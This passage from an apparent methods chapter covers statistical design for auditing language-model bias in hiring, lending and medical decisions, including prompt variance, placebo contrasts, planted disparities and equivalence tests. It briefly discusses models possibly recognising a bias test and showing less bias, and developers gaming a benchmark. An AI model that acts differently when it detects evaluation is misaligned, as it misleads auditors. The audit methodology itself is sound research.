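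A split design still has to score both versions of a profile under the same prompt. Otherwise a harsh wording could lower the score of one version only, and severity would no longer cancel. The analysis is simple, because each pair gives one difference:

```
lmer(difference ~ 1 + (1 | prompt))
```

The intercept is the average gap, and its standard error includes the variation between prompts. With equal numbers of profiles per prompt, the earlier shortcut, which uses the spread of the per-prompt gaps, gives the same result. But in the crossed design with 200 profiles, the shortcut would give a standard error of about 0.022 instead of 0.026, because it leaves out the gap-by-profile term.

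Extra runs are a poor use of calls here too, because scoring 1,000 profiles twice instead of 2,000 profiles once would raise the standard error of the forty-prompt split design from 0.015 to 0.016.

Prompts cost more than calls, since someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs $c_q$ and a new pair costs $c_p$, the cheapest split design for a given precision has

$$\text{pairs per prompt} = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_p}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{\sigma^2_q}}$$

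where $\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}$ is the variance of the differences under a single prompt, 0.26 in the example. If checking a paraphrase costs as much as scoring 100 pairs, the answer is 85 pairs per prompt, or about 24 prompts for 2,000 pairs. If it costs as much as ten pairs, the auditor should use about 74 prompts.

### What crossing is for

An auditor with a split design sees each profile under only one prompt, so gap-by-profile variance, the profile-by-prompt interaction and run noise merge into a single figure, 0.26. That is enough to calculate a standard error, but not to predict whether more runs would help or how few profiles a crossed design would need. To separate the components, the auditor needs the same profiles under several prompts, with at least two runs. The pilot should therefore be crossed, even if the main audit is split.

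Crossing is also useful when profiles are scarce. A hospital with only 200 suitable applications can score each one once, but must then use any remaining calls for repeats or new prompts. Messing compared these options on 200 questions from MMLU. Running each question three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. Running each question once was efficient until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. A plan based on a D study used all the questions first and then added prompts. With a large budget, its error was half that of the design that ran each question three times.

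### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing calls the general approach total evaluation error. It separates errors that shrink with more questions, wordings or repeated calls from the effects of deliberate choices, such as the rater model, temperature and scoring method. Researchers should report how sensitive the result is to those choices. Averaging over several rater models makes the result depend less on any one of them.

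In a simulation by Messing, naive 95 percent intervals became much less likely to contain the true average as items were added. Messing gave prompts, raters and temperatures equal amounts of variance and calculated the intervals from one randomly chosen combination. The intervals contained the true average 45 percent of the time with 20 items but only 5 percent of the time with 2,000. Using three prompts and including them in the analysis raised coverage to about 52 percent. Also using three raters raised it to about 84 percent, and adding three temperatures brought it to roughly the intended 95 percent. Messing chose those variances to make the effect easy to see, but naive intervals also had low coverage on real data. In the safety application, naive standard errors were 43 percent too small, and the intervals contained the target only 80 percent of the time. For ratings of political ideology,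 the standard errors were 41 percent too small, and the intervals contained the target only 49 percent of the time.

The safety application uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. Three language-model raters classified 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. About 94 percent of the responses were safe. The main contributions to the variance of the average safety rate were as follows.

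| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of raters | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Raters disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wordings that affect some raters more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Messing concludes that money is better spent on more raters than on more prompts or test items. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, adding items does nothing if the problem is disagreement between raters. Using three prompts and three raters instead of one of each on the same 141 responses cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three raters and eight runs cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. With no extra spending, using fewer responses and more raters lowered the standard error by 9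 percent.

These shares describe an average over five wordings and three raters. The effect of a single wording or rater is its share multiplied by the number of conditions in that average. This gives 43.8 × 3, or 131, for the choice of rater, and 12.4 × 15, or 186, for the interaction between wording and rater, which arises because a wording can affect some raters more than others. In a study with one prompt and one rater, the interaction therefore has a larger effect than the choice of rater. The interaction also accounts for more of the exploitable variance in Messing's simulation of developers gaming the benchmark, at 46 percent compared with 32 percent for the raters.

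No wording made the three raters stricter or more lenient as a group. But an employer that uses one specific model can't average out a wording's effect on that model by adding other models, so it has to test more wordings.

### BiAxisBias

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight models on 200 stereotypes about groups such as women, religious minorities and disabled people. They presented each stereotype in 401 prompt templates and recorded how often the model's answer endorsed it, collecting 641,600 responses. One template was a neutral question. The rest came in 20 sets of 20, each of which changed one feature of the neutral question:

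- the task, such as completing a sentence instead of agreeing or disagreeing
- the role given to the model, such as sociologist or military officer
- the source of the belief, such as the media or a famous person
- the tone, such as indignant or analytical

A smaller experiment changed only the wording, using five versions of one question, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?", at temperature 0. The answer changed at least once for 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype. Some of these changes were noise between runs, so Gan and colleagues also repeated identical prompts for 320 of the combinations. They found that 10.5 percent of the answers changed over three wordings, compared with 6.3 percent over three identical calls.

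The extra four percentage points come from rewording, but this difference may not hold for other models. When Gan and colleagues resampled the 320 combinations, the 95 percent interval for the difference was 1.0 to 7.5 points. When they resampled the eight models as well as the stereotypes, the interval widened to between −2.4 and 11.1 points. For individual models, the difference ranged from −8.25 to +15 points.

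The average scores also moved, with each model's endorsement rate varying by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings. Run noise alone would produce a range of about 2 points, according to a rough calculation from the repeated calls.

Gan and colleagues then asked how best to allocate 200 responses per model. They used each model's average over 360 templates, from the 18 sets with clear yes-or-no endorsements, as the correct answer. For each design, they drew 10,000 samples of the existing responses.

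| Design, 200 responses per model | Average error, in percentage points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 stereotypes | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and stereotype | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| All 18 sets, in nearly equal numbers | 1.75 | 5.5% |

An error of 10.63 points is very large when the correct rates range from 3.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 26.2 percent for GPT-OSS 20B. The random design, which is almost the same as giving every pair its own prompt, did nearly as well as careful balancing, so an auditor can get most of the benefit without an elaborate sampling plan. The number of sets covered mattered much more. The error was 6.28 points with four sets and 3.80 with nine. The broad designs' errors are small partly because the correct answer is defined as an average over the same 18 sets. The experiment doesn't test how well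 any design would predict results for a kind of prompt outside those sets.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Messing attributes less than half a percent of the variance to wording, while Gan and colleagues cut their error by more than 80 percent by using more templates. The results differ mostly because the two studies varied different things. Messing used five wordings of a request for the same judgement in the same format. The templates in *BiAxisBias* also varied the task, role, source and tone, and most auditors would count many of those changes as different instruments. Gan and colleagues checked 200 prompts for the task of choosing between two options, and none contained a direct question about whether the model agreed with the stereotype. In a separate experiment on seven models, changing the task explained 8.7 percent of the variance in individual answers, compared with about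 1 percent each for role and tone.

Messing's result should therefore be compared with the experiment that used five versions of one question, where rewording had a much smaller effect. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from the statistics each study reports. Gan and colleagues report changes within each model, which include that model's own reaction to the wording. Messing counts this reaction in the interaction between wordings and raters, not in the half a percent for wording. Messing also regards the estimate for wording as a lower bound, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they may resemble each other more than wordings by different people would.

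Messing analysed an average safety rate, and Gan and colleagues analysed an average endorsement rate, so neither study measured a gap between groups. A wording that raises both groups' scores by the same amount would count as an effect in either study but cancel out in a paired audit. Their figures therefore can't replace a pilot that measures the gap.

### What a pilot can get wrong

Suppose the auditor runs a pilot with 50 profiles, eight prompts and two runs, for a total of 800 pairs. The true gap-by-prompt variance in the example is 0.0036, but with only eight prompts the estimate could easily fall between zero and 0.011. About one such pilot in ten would produce an estimate of zero, and an auditor who accepted that estimate would go back to using a single prompt.

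Planning for the high end of the variance range is safer. To get a standard error of 0.02 from 2,000 split pairs, the auditor needs about 14 prompts if the variance is 0.0036 and about 41 if it is 0.011. Using too many prompts means checking some unnecessary paraphrases, but using too few may leave the audit inconclusive.

Messing compared a $16 pilot, with 30 items and three wordings, against the full ideology data, which cost $75. When raters compared two responses, the pilot predicted the variance of the full design to within 6 percent. When they rated responses on a scale, it underestimated the variance by about 25 percent because several small variance components were estimated as zero. The pilot correctly identified the largest component in both cases. But its data were a subset of the full data, so a pilot on new items could do worse.

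A pilot's results also depend on which models it includes. Messing had three sets of raters classify the same 24 safety responses. Disagreement about particular responses accounted for 24 percent of the variance among the original three raters, which differed in capability, and 61 percent among three newer frontier models. In simulations, variance components estimated on a cheap, noisy model predicted a frontier model's variance with errors of 127 to 154 percent, but the recommendation about what to add first was still right about nine times in ten.

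The effect of relying on a single rater also depends on the answer format. In the ideology data, using one rater raised the variance by 23 percent for ratings and 101 percent for comparisons, so a pilot with one format is a poor guide to an audit with the other.

For these reasons, researchers should use the pilot to choose the design, not to calculate the final interval. Messing suggests that they can put the pilot's variance components into the standard error of a later study, but any error in those components then carries over into that study's interval. An audit with 20 or more prompts can estimate the variation between them from its own data, so a bad pilot wastes some of the budget but doesn't make the result wrong.

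### A default design

The right starting point depends on the claim.

| Claim | Prompts | Models | Profiles and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model under its deployed prompt | The deployed prompt | One | As many profiles as possible, one run |
| This model under any equivalent wording | 20 to 40 checked paraphrases | One | Profiles split among the prompts, one run |
| Language models in hiring | Rubrics from several employers, each with paraphrases | Eight or more, from several vendors | Profiles split among the prompts and models, one run |

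The hospital audit specified earlier has only eight wordings. With the components from the worked example and 2,000 split pairs, its standard error would be 0.024, and a gap of 0.10 would have an interval from 0.04 to 0.16. That is precise enough to show that a gap exists, but not to estimate its size closely.

The broad claim is much harder to support. Suppose the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.08, another invented figure. With forty prompts and five models, the standard error is about 0.039 even if models and prompts don't interact, and a gap of 0.10 has an interval from −0.01 to 0.21. With eight models, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18. More prompts or profiles would hardly narrow either interval. If several of the models come from the same vendor, the true uncertainty is larger.

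Changes of task, role or tone like those in *BiAxisBias* don't belong among the paraphrases. An auditor who expects employers to use several roles should divide the profiles among those roles and report a gap for each role.

The auditor should also fix the number of prompts before the audit and report the results from all of them. In the worked example, if an employer tried ten equivalent prompts on very many profiles and reported only the smallest gap, the reported gap would average about 0.01 instead of 0.10.

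## Controls that keep the audit from producing the effect

An audit can have enough prompts and profiles and still report a gap that its own design created. If Black names tend to appear lower in the lists a model is given to rank, a preference for whatever comes first will look like a preference for White applicants. Auditors have several controls against such mistakes, and Vohra and Ravikiran used most of them in a study that tested whether a surprising result about charitable aid also held in hiring, lending and emergency medicine.

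### A bias that changed direction

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested fourteen models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, in which only the name signalled race and gender. When the models rated each request alone, from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.14), and Hispanic and Asian claimants had smaller advantages. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind White claimants (0.017 to 0.116), and there was no clear difference between Black and White claimants.

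Lukk suggests that differences in format like this explain why published audits disagree. The evidence is thin because only Asian claimants show a clear reversal, from +0.05 points to −0.067 positions, but the finding would be important if it held elsewhere. The regression behind the intervals has a random intercept for each model but no random slopes, so the intervals don't account for differences between models in the size of the gap.

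### The design of the follow-up study

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: two with publicly available weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). In each of the three domains, they combined each of 12 unnamed public profiles with each of the 40 names Lukk had used, which gave 480 applications per domain. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in sets of four. Each domain had four kinds of set, with 150 sets of each kind.

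| Kind of set | Applications | Names | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | One from each racial group | The usual paired comparison |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | All from one group | Shows whether models treat race differently from other details |
| Disguised | Of different quality | One from each racial group | Measures the gap without an obvious test |
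| Disguised placebo | Of different quality | All from one group | Shows how often the design gives a false alarm |

The audit included 36 planned comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On its own, that result could mean either that the models were fair or that the audit was too weak to detect a bias.

### Placebo contrasts

A placebo contrast compares two versions of a profile that differ only in an irrelevant, non-demographic detail. If changing a hobby moves the scores as much as changing the name, the auditor has no grounds for attributing the name's effect to race. In the disguised placebo sets, Vohra and Ravikiran assigned names from a single group to invented groups, so any difference between those groups was a false positive.

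*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why an audit needs a placebo edit, which rewords the text without changing the demographic. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the model's answer in 14.9 percent of them, and rewording one sentence instead changed 14.1 percent. The placebo should alter about as much text as the demographic edit does, because larger edits change more answers. In one of the paper's tests, paraphrases that altered 5 percent of the text changed 6 percent of the answers, and paraphrases that altered 60 percent changed 14 percent.

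Run noise, the variation between identical calls, is usually too weak a baseline. Yang and colleagues tested edits to patients' messages on two Llama models and found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded run noise, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

*Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used placebo edits in a study of hiring. It tested embedding models, which turn résumés and job postings into lists of numbers and rank each résumé by how similar its list is to the posting's. These models don't follow instructions, so they aren't raters in the usual sense, but employers can use them to decide which résumés anyone reads. The study measured how often a résumé in the top group fell out of it after an edit.

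When models selected the top five résumés, changing the name to signal another race or gender pushed out 46 percent of them on average. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect. Typing errors and changes in spacing usually mattered less, but for one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73 percent of the top five. The published version, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that retrieval models "can show comparable sensitivity" to both kinds of edit.

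These results show that the rankings are unstable, not that the models are unbiased. Suppose a paraphrase changes 14 decisions out of 100, seven in each direction, and a change of gender also changes 14, all against women. Only the change of gender reveals a bias. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant may have found a case of this. In one of their tests, changing male names to female ones pushed out 63 percent of the top résumés, while the opposite change pushed out only 28 percent.

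Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but it consistently lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

A reanalysis tested two Llama models on the 70 decision questions that Tamkin and colleagues had put to Claude 2.0. None of 14 demographic differences significantly exceeded the effect of a paraphrase, although describing the person as Black raised the log odds of a yes by 1.00 on the larger model. The tests compared the size of the changes in the answers but ignored their direction. Paraphrases could change individual answers just as much, but in opposite directions that average out to zero, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the average gap was an artefact.

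An auditor should calculate the placebo gap in the same way as the group gap, keeping the sign. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) does this by inserting "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same point in a text. Across five models, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, changed by +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". This is good evidence that the effect of "Black" doesn't come simply from adding a word. But "standing" is only one placebo, and another might have changed the scores more.

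### Planted disparities

A planted disparity is a difference of known size that the auditor inserts into the data to see whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the disguised rankings of emergency cases.

| Planted | Recovered | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

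The estimates track the sizes of the planted disparities, so the analysis can detect bias. But the two smallest estimates can't be distinguished from zero, and the disputed ranking penalty is only 0.067 positions. The study would therefore have detected a large bias in these rankings, but not one of the size that Lukk reported.

Inserting a disparity into the rankings tests only the statistics. It doesn't show whether the models detected the names, which Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge they did not measure. An auditor can check this with a question whose answer has to depend on the cue. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answers of the two Llama models changed in 87 and 96 percent of cases. Making the patient one year older, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect. For names, the equivalent check is to ask the model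 to guess the applicant's race, as Tonneau and colleagues did.

Rerunning the original materials can also check whether a method is able to find a known effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's aid requests to their five models, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White claimants and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher. Both gaps are in the same direction as the published ones, but both intervals include zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the aid requests may explain the reversal, and rightly call this a conjecture.

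### Balanced list positions

Models that compare several applications often favour certain positions in the list. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the application listed first gained 0.11 rank positions (0.03 to 0.18). If White names had always come first, this advantage alone would have produced a racial gap larger than the 0.067 in Lukk's study. If White names had come first in 40 percent of the sets and each other group's names in 20 percent, the false gap would still have been about 0.02.

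Randomizing the order removes the error from presentation order on average, but an unlucky draw can still put one group first too often. A Latin square removes the error exactly. With four groups and four positions, the auditor arranges the sets in blocks of four so that each group appears in each position once per block. Vohra and Ravikiran used an extended version that also gave every group the same mix of strong and weak applications.

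*The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes position as the largest effect in the study, at 0.094 standard deviations compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap. The difference between those two figures has an interval from −0.167 to +0.057, so the data don't show which is larger, and the paper's title is stronger than this result supports. But positions need balancing whichever effect is larger.

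### The same profiles for every group

Vohra and Ravikiran also made a mistake that their other controls did not prevent. To test whether wording mattered, they repeated the hiring ratings with two paraphrases of the instruction, but used only 120 of the 480 applications to save calls. With the first paraphrase, the rating gap appeared to reverse, from slightly favouring Black names to −0.32.

The cause was how they had chosen the 120 applications. Suppose an auditor goes through 12 profiles and 40 names in parallel, starting each list again when it runs out. Both numbers are divisible by four, so the first profile is paired only with names 1, 5, 9 and so on. If the list of names rotates through four racial groups, that profile gets names from only one group. Something similar happened here, and the Black names ended up on weaker applications. Under the original instruction, the applications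 that now carried Black names averaged 2.96 points, and those that now carried White names averaged 3.39.

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications under the two instructions, the effect of the first paraphrase shrank to −0.01 (−0.07 to +0.06). They then drew a new subsample in which every application appeared equally often with each group, and the effect was +0.01.

Statistical adjustment was not a reliable safeguard. The second paraphrase used equally unbalanced applications, but the original regression gave it a gap of only +0.01. The regression apparently corrected for application quality in one case but not the other. Balancing the subsample in advance is safer. An auditor can use existing data to check the balance by counting how often each profile appears with each group and comparing the groups' average scores under the original instruction.

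The choice of names can also make an audit produce the effect it is meant to measure. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of White men slightly lower than that of every other group. Two names represented White men. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. The apparent pattern across seven groups came mostly from the name Greg Baker, which was part of all seven comparisons.

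### Disguised comparisons

A model that sees four identical requests under four different names may detect the bias test and show less bias than usual. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When the requests were identical apart from names signalling different races, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations to disguise the test, it did so only 2 percent of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

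Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias. That may be right, but the dollar figures don't prove it. They are averages of each model's absolute gap, so random variation alone makes them positive. The disguised sets have more random variation because the requests differ. A disguised placebo would show how much of the $121 is noise, but none of Lukk's seven kinds of set is a placebo.

Lukk also argues that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when claimants differed in why they needed it. But the cause of someone's hardship, unlike a name, gives a model a reason to treat claimants differently. The hobby comparison by Vohra and Ravikiran is a better test. Their models tied applications with different hobbies as consistently as those with different names, so the ties weren't specific to race. The models never gave all four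 applications the same rank in the disguised sets.

It is also difficult to tell whether a model has recognized a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70 percent of the disguised sets as fairness tests. They also chose that answer for 74 percent of the placebo sets, which contained no comparison between groups, so the list evidently prompted it. When the question was open, they described only 2 percent of the disguised sets as fairness tests, compared with 89 percent of the transparent ones. They never mentioned a fairness test in response to the open question when applications were shown one at a time, so ordinary ratings may need less disguise than rankings.

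Disguise makes the estimates less precise because differences in quality add variation to the rankings. With the original 150 disguised hiring sets, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.25 positions or larger, nearly four times the published penalty.

### Correction for many tests

To correct for their 36 comparisons, Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor reports as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with

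$$\frac{k}{36}\times 0.05$$

Each p-value has its own threshold, and a result counts as significant if its p-value or any larger one is below the corresponding threshold. The smallest p-value therefore has to be below 0.0014 unless a larger one meets its own threshold.

The hiring gap of +0.047 points in favour of Black names has a p-value of about 0.04, far above the significance threshold after correcting for 36 comparisons. The lending gap of +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) is about three standard errors from zero, with a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003. It didn't meet that threshold either, but it would have been significant after correcting for the 12 rating comparisons alone, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0042.

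Vohra and Ravikiran were right to keep the full set of 36, since they had chosen it before collecting data. But the null result partly depends on that choice, and it doesn't mean all the gaps were zero. They say the ratings fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants. In hiring, this advantage appeared in four of the five models and was about half the size of Lukk's.

The main planned test was whether the hiring gap between Black and White applicants differed between ratings and rankings. The difference was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. This shows no sign of a reversal, but the interval is too wide to rule out one as small as Lukk's.

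An auditor should also check in advance that a result could still be significant after the correction. Part of the pain management audit used only six cases, so its test could not produce a p-value below 0.031. After correction for seven comparisons, no gap could have been significant, however large.

### Turning "not significant" into a bound

In a small or noisy audit, a gap can fail to reach significance even if the model is biased. An equivalence test avoids this by assuming that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains, the model then passes only if the data give evidence that the gap is within that margin. More data make it easier for a fair model to pass, whereas in an ordinary test they make even a trivial gap significant.

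Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results. The bound is the end of the 90 percent interval that is further from zero. The table's bounds for lending and emergency ratings are calculated from their published results.

| Black–White comparison | Margin | Bound | Published size excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.090 | 0.084 | Yes |
| Lending, rating | 0.090 | About 0.07 | Yes |
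| Emergency, rating | 0.090 | About 0.02 | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking, 150 sets | 0.067 | 0.174 | No |
| Hiring, ranking, 750 sets | 0.067 | 0.052 | Yes |

The smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in emergency medicine, so it cannot rule out a penalty of the published size in either domain.

The hiring result for rankings needs two qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets after seeing that the first 150 were inconclusive. They disclosed this and kept the new data out of the 36 planned comparisons, but the p-value of .013 doesn't account for the decision to continue. The margin also comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, while the bound is for Black applicants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the bound provides little evidence about whether the penalty for Asian claimants extends to hiring.

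An equivalence test can also succeed because the outcome rate is already near its limit. In the pain management audit, more than half of the model configurations offered an opioid to at least 95 percent of the White male patients in one set of cases. No other group could be offered opioids much more often, so a small gap in those configurations is weaker evidence of equal treatment.

### What the follow-up study leaves open

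The study used names as its only demographic cue, so its results may not apply to dialect or stated identity. It also used only 12 profiles per domain. The regression allowed some profiles to score higher than others but did not let the gap vary between them. If the gap varied as much as in the earlier worked example, with a variance of 0.04, using only 12 profiles would add an error of 0.058 points to the hiring rating gap, more than twice the reported standard error of 0.023. The estimate hardly changed when Vohra and Ravikiran left out each profile in turn, but this doesn't show what 12 different profiles would have given.

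They tested only two paraphrases, and only in hiring. The bound for hiring ratings is so close to its margin that a standard deviation of about 0.012 points between prompts would undo the result. The corresponding figure for hiring rankings is about 0.024 positions. Two paraphrases can't rule out variation that small, so the bounds apply to the instruction they used, not to every equivalent wording.

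The missing estimate of variation between runs is probably a minor limitation, but the reasoning setting may matter more. Most requests ran with reasoning switched off. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the hiring gap fell from +0.075 to +0.009 points. This test was exploratory, but many employers use models with reasoning on. The study is strong evidence against a large name-based bias in these models and settings, but much weaker evidence about the small gaps that Lukk reported.

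### Choosing a configuration after seeing the results

None of these controls helps if an auditor tries many models and prompts and publishes only the most convenient result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. The study used 37 tasks in which people had labelled texts, for example by whether a sentence in a party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the same texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as the human labels.

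Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest ones about half the time. This error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o produced a significant difference for 26 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. It missed 32 percent of the real differences and reversed another 4 percent.

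Someone who deliberately selected a configuration could reach the wrong conclusion about most hypotheses. For 68 percent of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. A typical configuration reversed only 4 to 16 percent of them, depending on the model, but someone looking for a reversal had at least 90 configurations to choose from. For 94 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one configuration produced a false one. With 90 independent tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce at least one false difference about 99 percent of the time, so the 94 percent figure mostly reflects the number of attempts.

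Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced the rate of false differences to about 10 percent. Adding model labels without a statistical correction raised it to 30 to 40 percent, despite the much larger sample. But 100 human labels are too few to detect many real differences, and even 1,000 left about 20 percent of conclusions wrong. The comparison also favours the human labels, because Baumann and colleagues treated the same people's labels as the correct answers.

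A correspondence audit doesn't need human labels to establish the right answer, because two applications that differ only in the name should get the same score. The auditor checks the measurement with placebo contrasts and planted disparities instead. An auditor does need human labels to compare real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. The risk of selecting a favourable configuration is the same in both kinds of audit.

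Preregistration reduces the risk that the audit itself produces the effect. Before collecting data, the auditor publishes a plan listing the models, prompts, comparisons, margins and rules for excluding answers, so readers can tell planned analyses from later additions. The plan should also include the details of the statistical calculations. In the pain management audit, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses, although its data had not changed. The program estimated p-values by random sampling, and adding another model had changed the random numbers. The audit team fixed this by giving each comparison its own random seed and using many more samples.

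A preregistered design can still be wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran's plan included the schedule that put Black names on weaker applications. They found the error by examining the composition of the groups, and they released the prompts, responses and code, so readers can check it.

The auditor should also report the gap under every planned configuration, as Baumann and colleagues recommend. One matched-résumé study of hiring, for instance, reports 48 specifications. If all the results are public, nobody can gain by highlighting the largest or smallest gap.

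Counting how many configurations gave a significant result is a poor summary. Suppose the true gap is 0.10 points under each of forty prompts, and the auditor measures each gap on separate profiles with a standard error of 0.05. About half the results will be significant, so the finding will seem to depend on the prompt even though the true gap is always the same. The average of the forty gaps has a standard error of only 0.008.

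## Which reported hiring gaps hold up

Most hiring audits use far fewer than forty prompts, and one of the largest uses only one. When a study never varied a facet, the best available check is its tipping point or another study that made a different choice for that facet. By these checks, several reported gaps look solid, but they usually support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract.

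### Race gaps under one prompt

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, each prompt contained the company's name, the job title, the location, the posting date and a candidate profile, but no employer description or hiring criteria. GPT-3.5-turbo gave White names more callbacks, while all thirteen later models favoured Black names, nine of them significantly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias reversed between model generations.

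Their intervals leave out the wording of the instruction, so each gap needs a tipping point. The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo extends about 0.305 points either side of the gap, so the standard error is 0.156 and the tipping point is

$$\sigma_q^{*} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{2.12}{1.96}\right)^2 - 0.156^2} = 1.07$$

The table shows the same calculation for every model, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and "none" means the published interval already includes zero.

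| Model | Race gap | Tipping point | Gender gap | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 1.07 | +1.92 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | none | −5.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 0.28 | −1.85 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1.51 | −0.84 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 0.33 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | none | −0.53 | 0.25 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 0.04 | −0.03 | none |
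| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | none | −0.68 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 0.49 | −2.12 | 1.07 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 0.11 | not tested | |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 0.51 | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | none | +0.11 | none |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 0.80 | −0.67 | 0.32 |

Almost any sensitivity to wording would undo the race gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, which also fail a correction for testing fourteen models. It is harder to say whether GPT-3.5-turbo's margin of 1.07 points is comfortable. The closest comparison is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which tested other models on IT résumés under four different instructions. When the models had little information about the employer, the standard deviation of the race gap across the four instructions ranged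 from 0.4 to 2.2 points, depending on the model. But each gap came from only about 220 pairs, so sampling error could explain most of that spread.

Therefore, none of the race gaps in the table has been tested with more than one prompt. Gao and colleagues write that their results show the bias depends on "how it is prompted", but they used only one prompt.

Only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023, which further weakens the claim about generations. That model also accepted 91 percent of candidates, which makes its gap hard to compare with the others. Near that rate, a gap of 2.12 points means White names had about 1.30 times the odds of a callback. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 42 percent, and its larger gap of 3.01 points means Black names had only about 1.13 times the odds.

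*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), a study of yes-or-no decisions in English and Dutch, found a bias in the opposite direction for GPT-3.5, which was more likely to say yes when the prompt stated that the person was female or African-American. When the prompt only implied the person's gender, the gender effect stayed significant in Dutch but not in English. So the direction of GPT-3.5's bias probably depends on the cue, the task or both. Because the model is now retired, nobody can run more prompts to find out which.

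Gao and colleagues also suggest that newer models are becoming more neutral. GPT-5.4-mini fits that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

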